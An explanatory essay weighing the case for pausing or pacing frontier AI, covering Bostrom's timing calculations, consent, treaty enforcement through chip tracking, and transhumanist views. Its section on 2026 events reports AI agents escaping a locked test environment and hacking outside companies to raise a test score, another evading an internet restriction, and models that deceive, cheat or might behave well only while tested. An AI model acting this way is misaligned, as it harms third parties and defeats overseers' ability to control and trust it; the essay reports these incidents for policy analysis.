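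Jones's planner accepts a much greater total risk when AI also lowers death rates. Extra years of good health lose their value more slowly than extra goods, such as a second car, and years of life are also what the gamble puts at risk. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends much more on the transhumanist hope of ending ageing than on cheaper goods and faster growth.

### Counting people who are not yet born

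The arguments so far count only people who are alive now. On an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later, safety matters far more than speed. Bostrom is also the best-known source for this conclusion. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", he estimated that each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses the chance for at least 100 trillion human lives. He still argued for putting safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay therefore loses only a tiny part of what the future could hold, whereas extinction loses all of it.

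The same arithmetic applies to a pause as to delaying a handover to machines. If civilisation could last a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years.

Bostrom's view stayed the same between the two papers. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, already records that a person-affecting view favours speed, because people alive now are likely to die within a century and technology might save them. The 2026 paper develops the person-affecting argument in detail and leaves the impersonal one for later.

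Even on the impersonal view, waiting for ever is not the best choice, because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching AI against these background dangers. The rule is the same as for a single person, with humanity's yearly risk of destruction in place of m. If that risk is 0.1 per cent, and AI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, a year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the danger from AI by at least 0.08 percentage points. That is an eighth of the reduction the average person alive would need. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish people who want to survive should accept more risk than that.

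Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong attacked its choice of a person-affecting view. One compared the view to the outlook of a sociopath and said that, by its logic, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. The comparison is unfair, since people can hold the view out of concern for everyone alive, but the point about earlier generations is good. If somebody in 1900 had offered humanity a 5 per cent chance of living 1,000 years and a 95 per cent chance of extinction, the formula would have favoured accepting, and almost certainly nobody alive today would have been born.

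Another reader defended the person-affecting view as close to what most people care about. Birth rates are falling, politicians argue mainly about people alive today, and in a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. This shows that most people care less about distant generations than about their own families, but not that they would be content for humanity to end as long as everyone now alive had a long and happy life, as the view implies.

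Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth and wanted to know what follows from one part of a more complicated morality, which is a reasonable thing for a philosopher to do. But the surgery comparison is much easier to remember than that restriction, and Kulveit, the safety researcher who also criticised successionism, predicted in the same discussion that people would quote the comparison as a general case for acceleration.

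### Would AI cure ageing, and would a pause prevent it?

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would cure ageing. A system far better than people at biology would probably find treatments they have missed, but cells, mice and patients would still take time to respond to a drug. Bostrom expects that AI systems just short of AGI would not quickly lower death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and more time to reach most of the world. In his basic model, however, death rates fall at the moment of launch.

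A slow start would not reduce the number of deaths a pause causes. If the cure comes ten years after the launch, a one-year pause delays it to the eleventh year, and the people who die in that extra year would otherwise have lived. But a slow start would change who has most reason to hurry. An 80-year-old American man can expect to live about eight more years, so he would probably die before the treatment came, with or without a pause.

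The number of years AI would add to people's lives matters more. Suppose that researchers remove 10 per cent of the danger each year. Under Bostrom's basic formula, an immediate launch is then best at any risk below about 19 per cent if AI would add 1,400 years, but only below about 6 per cent if it would add 20.

A pause at the frontier would also leave much medical AI unaffected. Fortune doubted that anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, needed a tiny fraction of the computing power that goes into a leading chatbot, so a cap on the largest training runs would not have applied to it. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, but Andreessen's example of car crashes has the same weakness, because companies can improve self-driving cars without training a general model more powerful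 than today's.

The proposed international agreement described earlier would restrict some AI research and keep lowering the amount of computing power at which monitoring begins, so it might eventually restrict medical projects too unless governments exempted them. Accelerationists can also reply that small, specialised models have not cured ageing and perhaps never will, because the work needs a system that can plan a whole research programme. If they are right, a pause would delay the cure. But such a system would be the kind that people fear, so getting its medical benefits sooner would also mean facing its risks sooner.

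Medicine might also advance without more advanced AI. One of Bostrom's critics complained that his paper gives no probability that ordinary biotechnology will greatly extend life in the next 20 to 40 years, and treats such a breakthrough only as a variation on its main model. In that variation, Bostrom finds that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI at less risk to their own lives than a ten-year wait poses today.

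Another reader suggested cryonics, arguing that someone willing to accept a large chance of failure could have their body frozen without risking anyone else's life. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but pointed out that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. A transhumanist who supports a pause has an obvious reason to support funding for research on ageing too, because if people lived longer, fewer would die during the pause.

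### How much safety does a year buy?

Bostrom chose rates of progress from zero to 99 per cent a year to cover a wide range of possibilities, but nobody has measured the real rate. Researchers can count how often a model disobeys instructions or fails a test, but they cannot convert those counts into the chance that a much more capable system will kill everyone. Estimates of the starting risk run from almost zero to near certainty, a range far wider than any difference a year of research would make.

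If the danger is large, a pause needs to produce only modest progress to save more lives than are lost to the delay. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent needs to believe only that a year's work would remove about 3 per cent of that risk. That seems very likely if researchers use the year well. They might find a better way to inspect what a model is doing, or learn that a method they had trusted does not work.

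But a year-long pause does not always produce a year's worth of progress. If it stops researchers from working with the most advanced models, they may learn little about the systems that will matter. It could even raise the risk, such as by letting more careless developers catch up, and would then lead to deaths both by delaying AI's benefits and by making a catastrophe more likely. The average person should oppose a pause that achieves nothing, even if they think AI is extremely dangerous, unless they would rather nobody built it at all.

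The calculation also assumes that AI either cures everyone or kills everyone. Some of Bostrom's readers pointed to a third outcome, in which the AI, or the people who control it, keep others alive in permanent servitude or misery. If medicine could extend life by centuries, that suffering could last as long. If a year of that suffering offsets a year of the good future, a 5 per cent chance of the bad outcome cancels a 5 per cent chance of the good one. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned AI might leave many people alive, which would make the gamble less deadly than p implies.

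### Who may agree to the gamble?

A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of the launch of superintelligence. Everyone would face the same danger, though their prospects would be very different. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want the launch sooner, because they have less to lose and cannot wait as long. If society gives extra weight to people who are worse off, as many philosophers think it should, the best launch date is even earlier.

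Bostrom rejects the objection that people who have reached 70 have already had a full life. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health during the rest. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so. Bostrom thinks that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since the young also want their parents and grandparents to live. But the grandchildren have more to lose, because without advanced AI they would have perhaps seventy years left and their grandparents ten.

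The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a step. He doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, because that would amount to a ban. He also expects that an ordinary person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

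Häggström has no survey to support this guess, and people might answer differently if they believed the offer was real. Cancer patients accept dangerous treatments every day. But his principle does not depend on the guess, because a patient may also refuse an operation that would probably help. Kulveit similarly complained that Bostrom's comparison to an operation left out the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that one can analyse a choice without deciding who should make it, and that the processes that determine the outcome will probably be neither fair nor fully legitimate anyway. That forecast may be accurate, but it does not give the heads of a few companies the right to decide.

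Consent is also a problem for a pause. An 80-year-old who would gladly take the gamble cannot take it alone, and a government that stops the launch has decided for him. Bostrom adds that the people with power over the date may always be people who can wait because they are neither very old nor very ill. They might delay the launch for a decade, and their successors might do the same for the same reason. A vote would not completely solve this, since nearly 30 per cent of the world's people are under 18 and could not vote, although they have the most years to lose if a launch goes wrong. Voters who chose to wait could at least reconsider a year later, but about 62 million people would have died by then.

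## What do accelerationists say against a pause, and how do its advocates answer?

Weighing the lives lost to delay against those saved by caution assumes that a pause is feasible, which many accelerationists doubt. They expect China to cheat, and they think only a world government could prevent that. These objections are strong against a long worldwide halt, but much weaker against the 2026 proposal by the heads of the leading laboratories to keep building AI at a slower pace.

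### What each proposal asks for

In its letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for new systems of auditing, certification and monitoring as well as a six-month pause, according to The New Atlantis. It also set a much stricter condition, quoted by Longterm Wiki, that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". Six months would hardly have been enough to reach that confidence.

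PauseAI, a protest group that started in the Netherlands in 2023, sets no time limit on a pause. It wants a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second statement, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Governments would keep the ban until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely, and strong public support. In the institute's own polling, 64 per cent agreed and 5 per cent preferred the status quo.

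Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the strictest rules. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) proposes moving all powerful computing hardware to sites that international observers can monitor. Nobody could keep more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 elsewhere, and states would destroy a rogue data centre as a last resort. Their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted the international agreement described earlier, under which the United States and China would lead the coalition and people could keep using the AI they already have.

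All of these are calls for a halt, but the best-known calls of 2026 were not. On 28 July, 1,224 employees of the leading laboratories published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among them. The employees wrote that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they asked for neither a stop nor a pause; in effect, they left open when the tools should be used. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

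State politicians soon joined in. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to coordinate their pace until they had made progress on safety, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. On 12 September the head of Anthropic went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check that it keeps its promises on safety.
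2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

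Lifland (2026) disagreed on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would want the United States to resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

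### Would China cheat?

In the interview with Hsu, Verdon predicted that the United States and China would secretly break any deal to pause. A good precedent for his view is the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for about twenty years.

That convention had no inspectors, but the 1987 American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles did, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under each other's inspection. The United States later accused Russia of breaking that treaty too, but the missile tests in question came after the inspections had ended in 2001. Supporters of an AI treaty therefore put most of their effort into inspection.

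AI training should be easier to inspect than germ research, at least for now, because training a leading model takes a great many chips in one place, while a laboratory that breeds anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines. Suppose a government wanted to secretly train a model with 10²⁶ calculations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, or 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so finishing in that time would take about 29,000 chips. With cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. If the government could hide only 1,000 chips, the same run would take nearly eight years.

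Inspectors could also count chips as they leave the factory, because very few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC produces most of the chips. Testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to such chips and tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He was arguing for export controls, but if a country can keep chips from a rival, inspectors can also track them.

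Some cheating would still be possible. China is building up its own chip industry, smugglers have moved chips past American controls, and nobody has a complete list of the chips already in use. Inspectors would also have to find out what each cluster was doing, since the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends that governments draw on decades of arms-control experience to design inspections that work even when rivals distrust each other. Nobody has yet tried such inspections on AI. They would need to expose any violation large enough to matter before the violator benefited from it, but they could miss some hidden chips.

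A country can also slow down without a treaty, but only for as long as its lead lasts. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, and that American companies have enough of a lead to take that time. He would protect their lead with limits on chip exports and better defences against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would require a deal with China. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would advance the frontier much further if the Americans stopped.

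The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's first essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to a quotation in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The complaint was predictable, because Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while urging his own government to deny it chips. Still, newspapers often denounce proposals that their governments later negotiate over.

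### Would enforcement take a world government?

Steve Hsu objected that if a pause treaty left out Singapore, Singapore would keep building AI and "win the game". He argued that the ban would therefore have to cover the whole planet, and that whoever enforced it would control everybody else by deciding which AI systems could exist. Verdon added that the enforcers would have to watch "every person in a basement" and outlaw whole branches of knowledge. Hsu compared the result to Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which humans have won a war against thinking machines and made building one punishable by death.

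Singapore is a poor example, because it makes no leading AI chips. It would have to buy tens of thousands of them from companies in the few countries that make them, and those countries could block the sales. Governments already limit nuclear weapons in roughly this way. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today nine countries have it. Keeping the number that low took inspections, sanctions and sometimes air strikes, but it did not require a world government.

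But Hsu's argument gets stronger the longer a pause lasts. If better algorithms shrink the smallest cluster worth monitoring threefold every year, as MIRI's researchers expect, inspectors who began with clusters of 9,000 chips would have to watch single chips after about eight years, which is close to the basement searches Verdon fears. Governments could slow this down by restricting research on algorithms, but those restrictions are the bans on knowledge that he objects to. People who want a pause of two or three years can therefore answer Hsu's argument fairly easily, while those who want a ban to last for decades have a much harder time.

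A slowdown in one country would not need an international authority. American legislators could impose Amodei's speed limit on American companies by ordinary law, as they do with limits on pollution.

### Is AI too useful for the comparison with nuclear weapons?

Verdon told Hsu and Greer that he detests comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons. He said nuclear weapons "have no utility", whereas intelligence creates order. The explosions may be useless, but governments have spent fortunes on the bomb because they think it deters attack. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses. Reactors supply about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium for them could also enrich it for a bomb. Inspectors allow centrifuges but check what the owners do with them, much as the proposed AI treaty would leave existing models running and restrict the training of stronger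 ones.

Verdon has a point about the temptation to cheat, though. A country can give up the bomb and still have nuclear power, but one that stopped at today's AI would lose whatever better AI could bring, from new drugs to faster growth. It would therefore have more to gain by cheating. Inspectors would also have a harder job, because they can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is but have no equally simple test of what a chip has been calculating.

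### Does fear of AI bring about what it fears?

Verdon's most unusual objection to a pause is that worrying about an AI catastrophe makes one more likely. He calls this hyperstition, a term he took from Nick Land, and compares it to driving, where "the car goes where the eyes look". The slogan covers several different arguments, some better than others.

The accelerationists' best argument against a pause is that warnings about AI encouraged people to build it. Verdon thinks that people who feared human-level AI described it so vividly that they gave the heads of the laboratories the idea of selling it. Greer reminded him that Sam Altman of OpenAI has given Yudkowsky some of the credit, and that people in Berkeley now admit they helped push the technology forward. OpenAI's founders were themselves partly worried about what Google would do with advanced AI. On this evidence, fear did speed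 up AI. But that is a reason to regret starting the race to build it, and a pause would at least stop that race.

Verdon also blames research into dangerous abilities. He said Anthropic had brought its trouble with the American government on itself by training a model for cyberwarfare instead of general intelligence. An accident at OpenAI a few weeks later supports him better. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies. They were trying to get a higher score on a test of their hacking skills, so the test itself had become dangerous. But OpenAI needed a more secure place to run the test, because skipping it would have left the company with equally skilled agents that it knew less about.

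His third argument is that future AI systems may learn to treat humans as enemies if some people want to unplug AI systems and bomb data centres. He thinks today's systems have little or no interest in surviving. They start up, read their notes like the man without a memory in the film *Memento*, do some work and shut down. If he is right, a pause would be safest now, before any system has a reason to resent it.

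The breakout also shows that a machine can do harm without wanting to survive. Verdon criticised people who fear AI for imagining machines as greedy and self-interested, like humans, but the agents that broke into other companies' computers were not selfish in that way. Amodei describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed its own members for the group's success while attacking targets nobody had asked it to attack.

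Fear can cause the thing people are afraid of, but whether it does depends on how they respond. If enough customers worry that a bank will fail and withdraw their money, it fails. Before 2000, programmers who feared that old software would misread the date spent years correcting it, and very little went wrong. Verdon makes some use of fear himself. When Hsu asked him what his nightmare was, he said, "I almost don't want to think about it", and then described a world government with a singleton in some detail.

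The idea also applies to accelerationists' fear of China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which each country sees its rival's defensive steps as preparation for attack. If Americans race because they are sure that China will, Chinese officials will see this and conclude that they must race too. By Verdon's own reasoning, his certainty that both sides would cheat makes cheating more likely.

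### Would a pause ever end?

Some opponents of a pause, including the pseudonymous essayist wolajacy, fear that it would become permanent. This worry doesn't depend on e/acc's philosophy, and there are precedents both for pauses that ended and for pauses that lasted. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. The following February they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how to resume safely. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding some research that makes viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017. California, however, decided in 1976 to approve no new nuclear power stations until the country had a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The federal government never opened a disposal site, and the ban lasted for decades.

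The biologists could finish the task they had set themselves, but California made its ban depend on something outside its control. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 seems closer to California's law, because its ban would depend on "broad scientific consensus". Scientists already disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a stubborn minority could prevent such a consensus for a very long time. This objection applies much less to the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

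Legislators could write a law that expires unless they vote to renew it, so those who want to continue the pause would have to justify it. But the law might expire while the danger remained. Supporters of a ban would answer that nobody should build superintelligence until someone can show it is safe, however long that takes. They and the accelerationists disagree mainly about which side has the burden of proof.

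### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

One objection comes from researchers outside e/acc who take safety seriously. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that if companies kept making chips during a pause but did not use them for larger training runs, they would have a huge stock of unused computing power when the pause ended. This is known in the field as a hardware overhang.

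Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run starts at 1 unit and triples every year. Without a pause, developers would train a model with 3 units next year and one with 9 the year after. If a two-year pause stopped training but not the growth in available computing power, they would go straight from 1 to 9. They would reach 9 no sooner than without the pause, but nobody would have used or studied a model at 3, and any unexpected problems would appear at once. Algorithms could also improve during the pause, making the jump larger.

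The obvious answer is to lift the pause in stages. If regulators let training runs triple in size only once a year after the two-year pause, developers would study a model three times the original size before reaching nine times that size, four years after the pause began. Governments could also limit chip production, though companies also want chips to serve their existing customers. Both solutions would keep regulators involved long after the pause formally ended, which makes the worries about permanence and control more serious.

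Amodei's speed limit avoids this problem because it would never stop progress completely, but somebody would have to measure the speed. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. In November OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, and better models have lower scores. Regulators could limit how fast the scores fall. But perplexity measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Much of the skill that makes an agent useful or dangerous comes later, when developers reward it for completing tasks.

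### Does safety research need more advanced models?

Belrose also argued that researchers learn to control AI by working with real systems, so a pause would leave them studying models too weak to teach them much. Amodei now makes nearly the same argument about 2023, saying that stopping then "made little sense" because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares learning to control AI from those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

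He thinks the models of 2026 are different. They can deceive, cheat and attack computers, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong and how to prevent it. Researchers could go on testing these models for years during a pause. So an argument that was quite good in 2023 is much weaker now, unless the next generation has important faults that today's models show no trace of.

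A much more capable system may well have new faults. It might, for example, notice every test and behave well until the test was over. Engineers cannot look for such a fault as they would in ordinary software, because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line. Amodei wants to keep developing AI slowly so that researchers can deal with new problems as they appear. Lifland and the researchers at MIRI think the methods for controlling superintelligence are so far from ready that dealing with its problems as they appear would be reckless.

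Amodei also has a commercial reason to prefer slowing down to stopping. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote. A company that had stopped training new models would be worth less. He denies that money comes first, and his proposals would burden Anthropic too. But Mowshowitz looked in the second essay for Amodei's reasons for believing that AI can be built safely and found none.

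### What the laboratories did in 2026

In 2026, companies that had always said competition would not let them stop paused some of their work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the cloud company Modal Labs, OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model. The pause lasted a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The company also held back its largest planned training run while it put new safeguards in place. Axios reports that Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

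Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during badly set-up tests. In August it announced that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped again after an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. The company also paused other work with its most capable models. Soon afterwards Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests. By late November, according to *AI #196*, OpenAI had released a newer model, Astra 6.2.

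These pauses show that a company can stop training partway through and resume later. They also show that a leading company can lose a few weeks without falling far behind, since OpenAI began to release Astra in early September and stayed near the front. At least two companies briefly stopped part of their AI progress, which counts against Verdon's claim that nobody has the power to stop progress.

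OpenAI's stops are poor evidence about a long pause. The first lasted two weeks, while Amodei wants to gain a year or two. Customers will wait two weeks for a better model, but over a year they could move to a rival, and the best researchers might go too. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, because its agents had attacked other companies and embarrassed it in public. It might not have stopped for a danger only to others.

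The first pause didn't solve the problem either. After OpenAI resumed training, another agent got past its controls in September. That incident was much smaller than the July attack, so the company may have made some progress. But two weeks were clearly too short to make its agents reliable. This supports both those who want a longer pause and those who doubt that anyone knows how to use one.

*Coordinated Pausing* had proposed a more ambitious scheme three years earlier. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, and when one company's model failed, the others would stop similar work too. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought that laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. In 2026 each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and its rivals had no duty to join in. Axios describes the companies as being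 in a prisoner's dilemma, since all of them might prefer to slow down, but each gains by continuing while the others pause.

Inspection has also started unevenly. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators have received less, because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets. If two American firms that volunteered for inspection are reluctant to give full access, Chinese and American officials will find it much harder to agree on what each may see in the other's data centres.

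### How accelerationists responded to the calls for a slower pace

Verdon's interview with Hsu came out in early July, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in and before either "Pacing the Frontier" or Amodei's essay, so he was not responding to any of them. In it he praised Elon Musk for preaching "straight up e/acc gospel" when Musk presented his plans for SpaceX. In September Musk replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That is a smaller concession than it sounds, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, not while a customer was using them.

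Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of acceleration, also agreed with Amodei, but they differed over competition law. Amodei asked for exemptions from it, because rivals that agree to hold back a product may be forming an illegal cartel. Altman thought the companies could begin without exemptions. Accelerationists have reason to be suspicious, because an agreement among the leading companies to slow down could also protect them from newcomers. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent evaluators, but insisted that a handful of organisations must not control AI and that open models should be able to thrive.

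The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. ChinaTalk's guests discussed his counter-attack and asked whether product liability, which lets people sue a company for harm its products cause, would be enough. Amodei wants to keep liability but add regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees. Lawsuits work well when a chatbot gives one customer bad advice, but they are of little use after a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

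Rao goes further than any of these critics in trying to reconcile the two sides, because he is an accelerationist who defends slower frontier development. His slogan that slow AI is fast AI adapts a soldiers' saying, which means that people who hurry lose time correcting their mistakes. The events of 2026 fit the slogan fairly well. OpenAI lost more than two weeks of training and a planned release because it could not control its own agents, and no law had required it to stop.

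## Why do some transhumanists want to slow AI down?

Some of the people who most want to live for centuries also want to stop anyone from building superintelligence soon, because they fear it would kill them before they could benefit from a cure for ageing. Transhumanism gives people a reason to want advanced technology, but how fast they should build it depends on how dangerous it is and what they would do with more time. Eliezer Yudkowsky has hoped for much the same transhumanist future for about thirty years, but he first called for building superintelligence as fast as possible and later for a worldwide ban.

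### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

As a teenager on the extropians' mailing list, Yudkowsky wanted the singularity to come soon. In September 1998, in a message headed *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he explained why he would not rely on people with enhanced brains. He wrote that the world might not last that long, that he trusted humans "even less than I trust AIs", and that the first enhanced humans would build AIs anyway, since it is easier to design a new mind than to untangle an evolved one. In August 1999 he reassured a list member who had asked about surviving the singularity. Given some open-source code for a self-improving AI and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory on the internet, he wrote, it would all be "over before anyone has time to panic". In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) he proposed an institution to bring the singularity about, and in July 2000 he founded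 the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI.

He saw no reason to wait, because he was not worried about what goals the AI would have. He reasoned that if some things really are right and others wrong, a superintelligence would find out which and act accordingly. He also reasoned that if nothing is right or wrong, a world in which AI kills everyone is no worse than this one.

A superintelligence might work out exactly what is right and have no wish to do it. If a program calculated the kindest possible action and carried it out, someone could change one line to make it do the cruellest thing instead, and it would be just as intelligent.

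Yudkowsky took years to accept this. In 2001 he still treated safeguards as a fallback in case life turned out to be meaningless, and he planned to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised what they would actually have done. The essays that Yudkowsky and Ruby list in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* describe a gradual change from 2000 to 2003. It was slow partly because each time he found a flaw in his argument, he repaired the argument and kept the plan. The institute also changed its purpose. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues say it aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly make themselves smarter.

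Even then, Yudkowsky did not ask governments to stop AI. In a 2016 Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he saw no reasonable law that could delay it for long. He called for a worldwide halt only in March 2023, in an essay for Time, after he had lost hope that safety research would be ready in time.

Yudkowsky's wish to defeat death did not change. On his website, he describes transhumanism as simplified humanism. Nearly everyone agrees that life is good and death is bad for a child, and he asks why that should change at some critical age.

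Yudkowsky's record gives sceptics some reason to doubt his judgment. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, aimed to draw attention to his bad predictions. Its author had first wanted to argue that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology had guided him at every stage of his career, but wasn't sure that claim was defensible. It does fit Yudkowsky in 1999. He deserves credit for giving up an idea he had built his life around, but having been so sure and so wrong at 19, he may also be too sure now.

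### The hopes behind the warnings

The idea of existential risk comes from transhumanism. Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, introduced it in a 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which was originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*. One of his categories of disaster, "crunches", covers futures in which humans survive but can never become posthuman. People who now campaign for a pause to prevent existential catastrophe are using a concept that originally included the failure of transhumanism.

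Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, isn't particularly attached to the human form either. In *Cosmopolitan Values Don't Come Free* (2023), he wrote that he would count it as a win if the future were full of strange artificial or alien minds enjoying themselves in ways he could barely understand. Verdon could agree with that, but Soares opposes building superintelligence now because he expects it to leave a universe without any fun or wonder.

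Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic, so he is not opposed to AI itself. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 letter expressing hope for "a long AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had.

### Enhancement under democratic control

Technoprogressives are transhumanists who want democratic governments to oversee enhancement and share it out fairly. James Hughes argued for this in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). In the Technoprogressive Declaration, issued in Paris in 2014, a group of like-minded transhumanists said that emerging technologies could make the world dramatically better or worse. Technoprogressives want regulators to test new treatments and public health systems to offer them to everyone. They also want people to be free to refuse treatments without falling behind colleagues who have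 had implants.

Technoprogressives have no single policy on AI, and some of them worry about it much less than Yudkowsky does. But they don't share the distrust of the state that usually leads accelerationists to reject a pause. Someone who thinks a government agency should approve a gene therapy before a clinic sells it will find it odd for a company to release a superintelligence without any approval. A technoprogressive may also want a delay for the sake of fairness, since a cure for ageing owned by three companies might reach their shareholders decades before it reached a village in Chad.

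Delay doesn't make anything fairer by itself, however. A government could do nothing about access to medicine during a ten-year pause, and many poor people would die in that time.

### The premises that divide them

Suppose someone's only aim is to live for another thousand years. She thinks AI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a year of safety research would cut that risk by a tenth, or two percentage points. By the calculation in the earlier section on lives lost to delay, waiting a year is worthwhile for her if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.65 percentage points, so she should want to wait. She should want the launch today if she thought the research would cut the risk by only a hundredth, or if she still expected it to cut the risk by a tenth but put the risk at 1 per cent.

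Counting future people can reverse the answer again. Suppose she thinks the research will remove only a hundredth of a 20 per cent risk, or 0.2 percentage points. If she comes to care about everyone who might ever live, the fall in risk needed to justify waiting shrinks to 0.08 points, as in the earlier example. She should then wait, even though her wish for a long life has not changed.

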